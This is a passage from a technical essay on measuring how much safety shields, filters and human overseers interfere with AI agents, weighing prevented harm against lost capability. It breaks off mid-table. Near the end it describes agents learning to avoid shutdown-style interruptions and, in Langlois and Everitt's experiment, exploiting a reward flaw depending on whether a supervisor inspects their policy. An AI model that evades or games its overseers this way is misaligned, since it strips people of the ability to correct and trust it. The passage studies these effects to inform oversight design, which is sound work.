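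This charge determines how much an override counts relative to queues. Suppose the queues differ by 6 cars on average if the shield does nothing, and by 2 if it overrides the controller at a quarter of all steps. With equal weights and a charge of 5, the total is 6 without overrides and 2 + 5/4 = 3.25 with them. The overrides are worthwhile as long as the charge is below 16, the value at which the two totals are equal.

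Pranger and colleagues tested three shields, with charges of 5, 7 and 9, in a traffic simulator. Their controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn, which worked well until 65% of the cars began to arrive on one road. All three shields then reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher charges intervened too little at first because their model counted no more than three waiting cars on each road, so it understated how much an override would help. Every 500 seconds the program updated the model and built a new shield. Eventually all three shields had the same waiting times and intervened equally often, so in this test errors in the model mattered more in the end than the differences between the charges.

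In another test, the shield gave priority to buses. Buses waited less, but traffic as a whole waited longer. The interference cost doesn't include the added delay because it counts only changes to the controller's choices.

Building these shields takes less computation if the designer assumes the controller follows estimated probabilities. An earlier method assumed the controller would do whatever was worst for the shield. For a junction with up to nine cars counted on each road, the earlier method took 632 seconds and the newer one 0.16 seconds. Pranger and colleagues found that shields from the two methods performed equally well, but the newer method loses the earlier one's protection against a controller that behaves much worse than estimated.

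Intervention costs can also be assigned to decisions about people. For example, a lender might have to accept two groups of applicants at similar rates over each month, so no single refusal breaks the rule. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues (2024) build overseers that meet such a fairness criterion at the lowest expected total cost of intervention. They present one algorithm for a fixed number of decisions and three for criteria that must be met at regular intervals. All four need probabilities for future decisions and for the cost of changing them.

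Suppose the lender must accept one more applicant from a group before the month ends, and two applicants from that group remain. The lender has just refused one of them, and reversing the refusal would cost 2. There is a 60% chance that the lender will accept the other applicant. If it doesn't, the overseer will have to reverse that refusal at a cost of 4. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the overseer should wait. But 40% of the time, waiting will cost twice as much as acting now would have.

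*Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) measures interference as the fraction of decisions that the overseer changes. In one of its examples, each decision is which of two companies' advertisements to show. An overseer could ensure that both companies appear equally often by forcing the advertisements to alternate. But if each original choice is a fair coin toss, this overseer changes half of them on average, even though the process was already fair in the long run.

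### Correcting early or late

Safety filters that make the smallest safe change to a command often rely on a control barrier function, *h*, which gives every state a number that is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. At each instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>p</sub>‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

Here *x* is the state, *u*<sub>p</sub> is the command the agent proposes, *u* is the command that will run, and *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change. The designer chooses α, a positive number. The constraint limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero, so a machine that starts inside the safe region stays there.

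Suppose a robot is a distance *d* from a wall and driving towards it at a speed *v*, which it can change almost instantly. The simplest choice is *h* = *d*. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, so the constraint becomes *v* ≤ α*d*, and the filter uses the lower of the proposed speed and α*d*. If the agent proposes 2 metres per second and α is 0.5 per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 4 metres from the wall. It then limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second at 3 metres, 1 at 2 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre.

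The robot takes 2.8 seconds to go from 4 metres to 1 metre from the wall, compared with 1.5 seconds at full speed. It takes about 12 seconds to come within a centimetre of the wall, compared with 2 seconds at full speed, and never touches it. If the robot has to reach a charging socket on the wall, the designer needs a different *h*.

The result also depends on α. If α is 2, the filter doesn't act until the robot is 1 metre away, but then starts slowing it at 4 metres per second squared instead of 1. Each filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its own constraint, so "minimum change" doesn't determine whether corrections are early and gentle or late and abrupt. At the extreme, the filter does nothing until the last moment when a full correction still works, like the "least restrictive" filter for the car that brakes 40 metres from a wall.

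Now suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, can only brake gradually, and has a filter that makes one decision per second. The agent never proposes to brake. An early filter starts braking 8 metres from the wall, at 1 metre per second squared for four seconds. A late filter starts braking 2 metres from the wall, at 4 metres per second squared for one second. Both stop the robot just at the wall.

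| Score | Early filter: four corrections of size 1 | Late filter: one correction of size 4 | Which filter scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 4 | 1 | Late |
| Total size | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Sum of squared sizes | 4 | 16 | Early |

The right score depends on what the corrections do. Counting corrections makes sense if each one interrupts a person. Total size is suitable when the harm grows in proportion to the correction, and squared size when it grows faster, such as the damage to a fragile load when a robot brakes hard.

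None of the three scores includes the time lost. The robot covers the last 8 metres in 4 seconds with the early filter and 2.5 seconds with the late one. The scores are also calculated as if the agent would never have braked or turned. If it had planned to turn away 3 metres from the wall, the late filter would never have acted, but the early one would already have slowed the robot from 4 metres per second to about 2.4. But the late filter relies on the brakes working perfectly. If they delivered only 3 metres per second squared, the robot would hit the wall at 2 metres per second with the late filter, while the early filter would still stop it in time.

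The count also depends on how the analyst divides up time. At 100 decisions per second, a filter that brakes early would record 400 corrections and one that brakes late would record 100, for the same two movements. If the analyst instead counts each unbroken stretch of braking as one override, the count is 1 for each filter.

The share of steps changed also doesn't show how long each deviation lasts. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2019) reports both the share of steps at which a shield leaves the output unchanged and the longest unbroken deviation that can occur while the controller is obeying the rule. An overseer that changes every tenth step and one that takes over for 100 consecutive steps out of 1,000 both deviate 10% of the time. But the first never deviates for more than 1 step in a row, while the second deviates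 for 100, which could be long enough to ruin a task with a deadline.

With a language model agent, an analyst can still count and time overrides, but retries distort the count. An agent that tries five versions of a blocked command generates five overrides, even if the overseer objected to the same thing each time, while an agent that gives up after the first block generates only one. Size is harder to measure because commands have no natural scale. A small edit can matter a great deal, as with the one branch spared out of forty, and a completely rewritten command may do exactly what the original did.

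### When the smallest change now costs more later

Filters and shields often make the smallest correction at each step, regardless of its later effects. Suppose a robot is about to hit a shelf and can avoid it by turning 5 degrees left or 10 degrees right. A filter that minimises the immediate change turns the robot left. If the aisle on the left is a dead end, the filter soon has to stop the robot, whereas the larger turn would have needed no further correction.

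Pandya and Wakankar used the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two outputs differ, to measure the benefit of looking ahead. In the traffic light example, changing one light gives a distance of 1, and changing both gives 2. Their test rule involves three on-off signals, which we can call "request", "busy" and "done". After each request, the controller must turn "done" on within five steps and keep "busy" on until then. They assumed that each signal was equally likely to be on or off.

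A shield that only had to enforce the rule left the output unchanged at 25% of steps. Limiting the deviation to one step after the controller recovered raised this to 71%. Choosing the output with the smallest Hamming distance at each step raised it to 83.3%, regardless of the shield's limit on duration, and minimising the expected distance over the next ten steps raised it to 85.7%. These percentages would be different for a real controller, which would break the rule much less often than the random signals used here.

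The gain from looking ahead comes from how the shield breaks ties. When a request is open and the controller turns on neither "busy" nor "done", the shield must turn one of them on, and the Hamming distance is 1 either way. "Done" closes the request, but "busy" leaves it open, so the next step may need another correction. For the shield that looked at only the current step, the two options tied, and Pandya and Wakankar's tie-breaking order favoured "busy".

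A short calculation that ignores the five-step deadline reproduces both results. Let *A* be the share of steps at which a request is open. A new request arrives at half of all steps. At the other half, a request is open only if one stayed open from the previous step.

- If the shield turns on "busy", an open request stays open whenever the controller doesn't turn on "done", which is half the time. So *A* = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × *A*, which gives 2/3.
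- If the shield turns on "done", a request stays open only when the controller turns on "busy" but not "done", which is a quarter of the time. So *A* = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 × *A*, which gives 4/7.

The controller turns on neither signal at a quarter of the steps with an open request. The shield therefore deviates from the controller at one step in six if it chooses "busy" and at one in seven if it chooses "done".

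In the same example, the smallest change can be the wrong choice even without a tie. Suppose changing "busy" costs 1 and changing "done" costs 1.1. A shield that minimises the immediate cost always changes "busy", at an average cost of 1/6, or 0.167, per step. A shield that always changes "done" has a lower average of 1.1/7, or 0.157.

Looking ahead requires forecasting what the agent will propose, which is much harder for a coding agent than for three random signals. But designers can sometimes see the problem without a forecast. Suppose a hook silently replaces a command that deletes remote branches with one that deletes local branches. This is a small change, but the agent may then plan its next steps as if the remote branches were gone, much as the bus arbiter carried on after its blocked transfer. Several of those steps may then need overrides too. Blocking the command and explaining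 why is a larger change at first, but it lets the agent plan around what really happened.

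## Weighing prevented harm against lost capability

Whether an overseer's corrections were worth making depends on how much harm they prevented and how much capability the agent lost, so counting the corrections and measuring their size can't settle the question. An analyst can compare the harm and the lost capability only by putting them on one scale. The simplest case is a single action that the overseer either blocks or allows.

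### A threshold for a single action

Let *p* be the probability that the action would do harm, *H* the size of that harm, *C* the value of the action if it is harmless, and *a* the cost of the human attention that each block takes up. If a blocked action is worth nothing, blocking yields −*a*, and allowing yields (1 − *p*)*C* − *pH* on average. Blocking is therefore better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *a*, or equivalently *p* > (*C* + *a*)/(*H* + *C*).

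With *C* = 5 and *a* = 1, the overseer should block an action that could do 1,000 units of harm if *p* is above 6/1,005, or about 0.6%. If the action could do only 100 units of harm, the threshold is 6/105, or about 5.7%. Without the attention cost, the overseer's rule is the same as one doctors use to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the threshold as *L*/(*L* + *P*), where *L* is the loss from treating a healthy person and *P* is the gain from treating a sick one.

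An overseer can thus be right to block an action that is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above 23%.

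Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. For example, an analyst might credit a block with *H* for preventing harm and also charge *H* for allowing the same harm. This counts the harm twice and roughly halves the threshold, from 0.6% to 0.3%.

The rule assumes that a block prevents all of the harm and loses all of the action's value. But a block can also change what the agent does next, as *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) points out in a study of guards for language model agents. If the agent causes the same harm by another route half the time, the 0.6% threshold rises to 1.2%. If it usually finds a safe way to finish the task, *C* includes only the retry, and with *C* = 1 the threshold falls to 0.2%.

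### When the overseer can ask a person

Doctors can also order a test before they decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this case, one between doing nothing and testing, and one between testing and treating. An overseer's equivalent options are to allow the action, ask a person, or block it.

If only questions take up the person's attention and the person always answers correctly, asking costs 1. Allowing an action that has probability *p* of causing harm *H* has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, where *C* is the loss from blocking a harmless action. When *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 5, asking is best for any *p* between 0.1% and 80%.

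That range shrinks quickly if the person makes mistakes. If they approve every harmless action but catch only 80% of the harmful ones, asking is best only when *p* is between about 0.13% and 2%. If they catch 17%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did early in a session, asking is never best at any value of *p*.

Asking an overseer to review more actions can also let more harm through, because the overseer tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of checks and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 checks, sending all 125 proposed actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of the actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

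### From single actions to whole tasks

For a longer task, the quantity to estimate is the intervention advantage, the expected gain from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. For a single action, this equals *pH* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *a*, so the threshold rule amounts to intervening when the advantage is positive. Over a whole task, the advantage also includes the intervention's effects on everything that happens afterwards.

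A high risk of failure does not by itself justify intervening, because it describes only what happens if the agent continues. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations with the same risk score of 0.82. A stronger model could rescue one run, but nothing could save the other. The paper scores success as 1, failure as −1 and quitting as 0, and subtracts 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for each step. The table applies this scoring to three invented situations, leaving out the step penalty.

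| Chance of failure if the agent continues | Chance of success after a handover | Value of continuing | Value of handing over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | −0.64 | 0.75 | Hand over |
| 82% | 18% | −0.64 | −0.69 | Quit |
| 10% | 99% | 0.80 | 0.93 | Hand over |

A handover is worthwhile at a 10% risk of failure in one case and wasteful at 82% in another. More accurate risk scores would not help, because all three are already correct. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, overseers made better choices when they learned from the results of interventions rather than from failures. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions can lower an agent's success rate by disrupting its work.

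When an overseer needs to step in also depends on how easily the action can be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. The overseer can let the agent open the file and see what it does next, but has to stop the email before the agent sends it.

The value of one review can also depend on how many other actions go unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the average cost per action as

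*c*(1 − *x*) + *hx*(1 + β*x*),

where *x* is the share of actions that run without review, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the team should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If β is 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when *h* is 0.3 times *c*, but only 8% when *h* is 0.8 times *c*.

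### Three ways to report the trade-off

Evaluators who compare whole overseers can combine harm and capability into one weighted score, set a limit on harm and maximise capability within it, or report both numbers without weighting them. These methods can give different results, as they do for these four invented overseers.

| Overseer | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Tasks completed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
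| Light | 10 | 950 |
| Medium | 4 | 920 |
| Firm | 3 | 850 |
| Strict | 1 | 800 |

A weighted score is the number of completed tasks minus a penalty for each harm. Light scores highest if the penalty is below 5 tasks, Medium if it is between 5 and 40, and Strict if it is above 40. Firm never scores highest. This method assumes that somebody can state the penalty and that it is the same for the tenth harm as for the first.

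With a limit, the evaluator has to state an acceptable level of harm instead. Medium is the best choice if the limit is 4 harms, and Firm is the best single overseer if it is 3. But a team could do better than Firm by randomly assigning two thirds of tasks to Medium and the rest to Strict, which also results in 3 harms but completes more tasks (880). *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a general theorem that, for problems with a single limit, some mixture of two policies, each optimal for a fixed weight on the limited quantity, is always among the best solutions.

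A limit on harms also implies how many tasks the team gives up to prevent one more harm. At a limit of 3, that number is 40, because allowing one more harm would let the team complete 40 more tasks. Mathematicians call this number a Lagrange multiplier. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a training program can find the multiplier by raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays within the limit.

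An overseer can require that an action's expected loss be no greater than the loss from abstaining and that its probability of a large loss be below a limit. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent proceed only if both conditions hold. Suppose an action has a 0.3% chance of losing 1,000, and abstaining would lose 5. The action's expected loss is 3, so it meets the first condition, but a 0.1% limit on the probability of a large loss would block it.

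The remaining option is to publish the frontier, the set of overseers that no alternative beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. This requires no weights for the two measures, but it often doesn't settle which overseer to choose. *Influence Is Not Authority* reports results for every threshold of its guards and recommends none. At thresholds where the guards flagged no benign actions, a guard based on Llama missed 75% of unauthorised actions and one based on Gemma missed 62.5%. Some evaluators reduce a frontier to the area under its curve, but this reintroduces weights, because the area includes settings that nobody would use.

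Turan used all three methods on the same guard and the same 125 coding-agent actions, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. The weighted score gave a penalty of 50 for allowing a forbidden action and 1 for questioning a safe one, and the lowest total penalty came from sending almost everything to a person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed which policy scored best. With a limit of zero missed dangers, the guard had to question nearly all the safe actions. The full curve showed the same weakness without requiring a choice of penalties.

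### Reading the price off the threshold

People who can't say how many times worse one error is than another may still be able to say how much risk they would accept. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), a method for evaluating medical prediction models. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues explain it with prostate biopsies in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008). If a man would have a biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20%, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at that threshold are 80 to 20.

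The method then scores a model by its net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>),

where *n* is the number of patients and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the threshold. Vickers and colleagues calculated this for 740 men, of whom 192 had cancer, and compared a prediction model with giving everyone a biopsy and giving nobody one. The model did best at thresholds from about 10% to 90%. They estimated that most men's thresholds would be between 10% and 40%, so nobody had to agree on an exact figure.

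For an overseer, true positives are prevented harms and false positives are false blocks. The 0.6% threshold from earlier implies that preventing one harm is worth 166.5 false blocks, and the 5.7% threshold implies 16.5. A team that picked its threshold by trial and error can use this calculation to check whether it agrees with the tradeoff its threshold implies.

The same calculation can estimate how bad an error is relative to asking a person, as implied by a language model's own behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to predict decisions such as loan approvals, then either act on each prediction or pass it to a person. They also gave the models information about how accurate each prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini passed half of its predictions to a person when their accuracy was about 53%, which implies that an error is about twice as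 bad as asking. For GPT-5-nano, this threshold was 91%, which implies that an error is 11 times as bad. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated threshold was above 100%, which would make sense only if asking were better than acting correctly without asking.

A threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are right. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The model would still rank patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the models' behaviour that their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. Errors of that size would make a threshold of 0.6% unreliable.

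### Why most blocks can be false and still worthwhile

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and an overseer blocks 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful. The overseer blocks 95 of those and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks stop harmless actions.

With *H* = 1,000, *C* = 5 and *a* = 1, the overseer prevents 95,000 units of harm. Subtracting 59,994 for false blocks and 95 for the attention spent on correct blocks leaves a net gain of 34,911. This is the same net benefit as preventing 35 harms per million actions with no false blocks. If *H* is 100, the same overseer prevents 9,500 units of harm but causes a net loss of 50,589.

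The threshold rule gives the same answer. An action this overseer flags has a 0.94% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.6% threshold for large harms but below the 5.7% threshold for smaller ones. The share of blocks that are false therefore can't show whether an overseer is worth having.

Test results can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful actions than real work does. If half the actions in a test were harmful, 99% of this overseer's blocks would be correct. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. It assumes that the harmful and harmless actions are otherwise the same in both settings, which is doubtful if testers wrote the harmful ones.

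### Objections to weighing harm against capability

Rare catastrophes can account for most of the expected harm even when none appear in a log. Suppose ordinary harms of size 100 happen once in 10,000 actions, and a catastrophe of size 1,000,000 happens once in 10 million. The catastrophes then contribute 0.1 expected harm per action, ten times the 0.01 from ordinary harms. But a log of 100,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe. With none in the log, the usual 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate is about 3 in 100,000, so the expected harm from catastrophes could be anything from zero to 30 per action. Late failures in long tasks are also hard to estimate because, as Lin and colleagues point out, few runs get that far. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 out of 1,000 get through 50 steps.

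A team can partly avoid this problem by calculating the probability above which blocking is worthwhile. For a harm of 1,000,000, with the same *C* and *a*, that threshold is 6 in a million. The team then has to judge only whether the risk could plausibly be that high. No overseer can reliably tell a risk of 2 in a million from one of 20 in a million by looking at a command, so it is usually more practical to set a rule for a whole class of actions, such as asking before any deletion of a production database.

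Some people object to weighing certain harms against benefits. Richens and colleagues cite the medical principle "first, do no harm", under which a doctor's duty not to harm patients outranks the duty to benefit them. Even a limit on harm implies an exchange rate, such as the 40 tasks per harm in the earlier example. Defenders of a limit can fairly reply that this rate results from their decision and was not the reason for it, but they should still know what it is. An absolute ban on an outcome is harder to defend because it lowers the threshold to zero, so the overseer must block anything with the slightest chance of causing that outcome. Bans work better for actions that a program can recognise.

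Costs and benefits may also fall on different people. In Elkan's example, the bank pays for fraud, while the customer bears the annoyance of a refusal, which the bank estimates at $20. If refusing a $1,000 payment leaves a traveller without a room and the true cost is $500, the probability of fraud needed to justify the refusal rises from 3.8% to 34%. Whose estimate to use is a question of fairness that no formula can settle, but evaluators can at least report each group's losses separately.

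The amount of harm an override prevents depends on what the analyst compares the override with. Analysts usually compare it with letting the agent continue, which is why developers of self-driving cars simulate what would have happened if a driver had not taken over. But Richens and colleagues let the analyst choose the default for comparison, which for a medicine might be a placebo or standard care. If an overseer stops an agent from repairing a broken website, the owner is worse off than if the agent had continued, but no worse off than if there had been no agent.

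The choice of default affects decisions once harm counts for more than an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected value, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. For example, an agent might succeed in 70 of 100 runs on its own. One overseer rescues 10 failing runs and ruins none, which gives 80 successes. A second rescues 20 and ruins 8, which gives 82. If the default is the agent working alone and λ is 1, the first overseer scores 80 and the second scores 82 − 8 = 74. If the default is no agent and no completed tasks, neither overseer makes any run worse than the default, so the second scores higher, 82 to 80.

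## Experiments with simulated and robotic agents

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a task with different overseers, or with none, and they decide in advance what counts as harm. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Either car can speed up, hold its speed or slow down. The closer the agent follows, the lower the cost of the run.

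The agent learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. It practised for 12,000 runs without a shield, with a small penalty for crashing. Brorholt and colleagues then added a shield that replaced any action that could lead to a crash. Sometimes several safe replacements were available, so they tried four ways of choosing one: picking at random, minimising overrides, minimising cost, or following the agent's own ranking. They also trained an agent with the shield from the start, so it chose only among safe actions.

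| How the shield was used | Average cost | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe replacement (baseline) | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Replacement that minimises overrides | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
| Replacement that minimises cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| Replacement the agent ranks highest | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| Agent trained with the shield in place | 6,912 (−39.2%) | Not applicable |

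All five rows use the same shield, so permissiveness is identical, but the cost varies by a factor of 1.7. Among the first three rows, the cost is higher where there are fewer overrides, probably because the count doesn't reflect what each replacement does. Suppose the agent proposes to speed up when only holding speed or braking is safe. Braking opens a gap, so the shield may not have to act again for a while, but the car falls behind. Holding speed keeps the car close, so the agent's next attempt to speed up triggers another override.

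In the table, minimising overrides adds 420 to the cost compared with random replacement and avoids 2.07 overrides, or about 203 per override avoided. Minimising cost saves 603 but adds 3.93 overrides, a saving of about 153 per added override. Minimising overrides is therefore better than random replacement only if avoiding an override is worth more than 203 units of cost, and minimising cost is better only if avoiding an override is worth less than 153.

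The agent that trained with the shield did far better because it learned to drive well within the shield's limits, while the other agent had learned a strategy that the shield kept overriding. Most of the difference between 11,371 and 6,912 therefore comes from how the agents were trained, not from what the shield forbids. The override count doesn't measure this effect, because the agent trained with the shield has no overrides.

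### Jerky corrections and slow shields

The simulated cost doesn't count the overrides themselves, but frequent corrections can be harmful on a physical machine. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) addresses "chattering", in which a filter repeatedly pushes a machine back from the edge of the safe region because the agent keeps heading for it. Chattering worsens the machine's performance and may also make it less safe, because the filter's guarantee relies on a model of the machine, and the model's stated margin of error may not hold for rapid changes that engineers never tested. Large single corrections can cause similar problems. The paper's remedy is to have the filter look more steps ahead.

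A shield can also slow down an agent that it never overrides, because it has to check every command. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores shields on whether they correct every unsafe command, how much time and memory they use, and how permissive they are. The paper measures permissiveness by counting overrides, which makes it a measure of interference.

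One shield for a small four-rotor aircraft calculates a safe command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, from the aircraft's tilt η and its rate of rotation ω. It replaces the agent's command if that command differs from the safe one by more than 0.59. For example, if η and ω are both 0.1, the safe command is −0.177, and the shield allows anything from −0.767 to 0.413. A search program sets the threshold to minimise unnecessary overrides. An older method predicts the aircraft's next state and checks it with a long polynomial.

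Shi and colleagues compared their new shields with older ones on a range of control systems. The new shields corrected every unsafe command. The older shields overrode the agent about 1.5 times as often, took 2.2 times as long and used 3.9 times as much memory. A larger share of the new shields' overrides was also necessary. Because the new shields did better on every measure, the comparison didn't require weighing overrides against time or memory.

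*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) sets a required level of safety and compares the permissiveness of the shields that reach it. The paper's new shields were the most permissive in most cases. But the version that updates itself while the agent runs added the most computing time, and the time needed to build it grew in proportion to the length of the run.

### Training with an overseer present

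In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the overseer is removed after training, whereas Brorholt and colleagues kept the shield on. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, some with a safety filter and some without, using ten random starting points for each set-up. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without. If success or reward fell sharply without the filter, they concluded that the agent had become dependent on it.

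These are the results for docking with one of the filters and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| Task | Penalty for overrides during training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

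An agent can become dependent on the filter because the filter keeps it from experiencing the consequences of its mistakes. If the agent approaches too fast, the filter slows it down before it crashes. Some agents became dependent and others did not, even though they differed only in their random starting point. A penalty for each override made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

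Success rates can also fail to show how much agents depend on a filter. In tests of another filter on a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a penalty for overrides docked 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limits on an average of 155 of 230 steps, and with it on, the filter overrode them on 242 of 349. Agents trained with a penalty of 0.001 per override, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, needed about one override per run and docked 88% of the time, but their runs were about twice as long, at 710 steps.

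Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's correction as if the agent had chosen it. With the same filter and PPO, none of the resulting agents docked, and the filter overrode them on almost every step. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with a filter but only about 65 on average without one, so they had become dependent on it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept the agents from exploring other options.

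The most reliable approach across all the tests was to train without a filter and penalise actual violations. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not on a real spacecraft. When training itself has to be safe, the recommended approach is to use the filter and penalise overrides.

More recent experiments show larger benefits from training with an overseer. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in a grid world had to avoid lava. Agents trained with a shield earned high rewards early and broke few rules, while those trained without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but broke rules throughout training.

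*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer waits are better because they reduce communication. Without the overseer and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole on a cart. The experiment removed both together, so their separate effects are unknown. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty could account for much of the difference.

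### Agents that ignore overrides

A penalty for overrides gives an agent a reason to avoid them, which it may do by behaving safely or by evading the overseer. Even without a penalty, an override can change what an agent learns if it reduces the agent's reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. Because of these shutdowns, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

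Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy. At each step the robot follows

θ*I* × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ*I*) × (its own policy),

where *I*, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often interruptions take effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions are, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

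Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the best action available in the next state.
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the action that the agent actually takes next.

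Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning estimates the value of a trip outside as if the robot will then carry in a box. Sarsa's estimate includes the shutdowns, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that was executed.

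The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruption would prevent. One schedule that allows this sets θ to 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps. After a million steps, the overseer would still have to let about 7% of interruptions fail. That failure rate is tolerable for a robot in the rain, but not if a single failure could kill someone.

Safe interruptibility also creates work for the overseer. The robot has no reason to evade shutdowns or to act in ways that make fewer of them necessary, so it will keep going out, and somebody will have to carry it back on half of its trips.

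### Agents that evade overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that inspect the agent's whole policy. In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place.

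If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives −3. The environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose 10% of the time. The table shows what four algorithms learned and the average reward those choices yield. Evolution strategies tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most.

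| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Proposed action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
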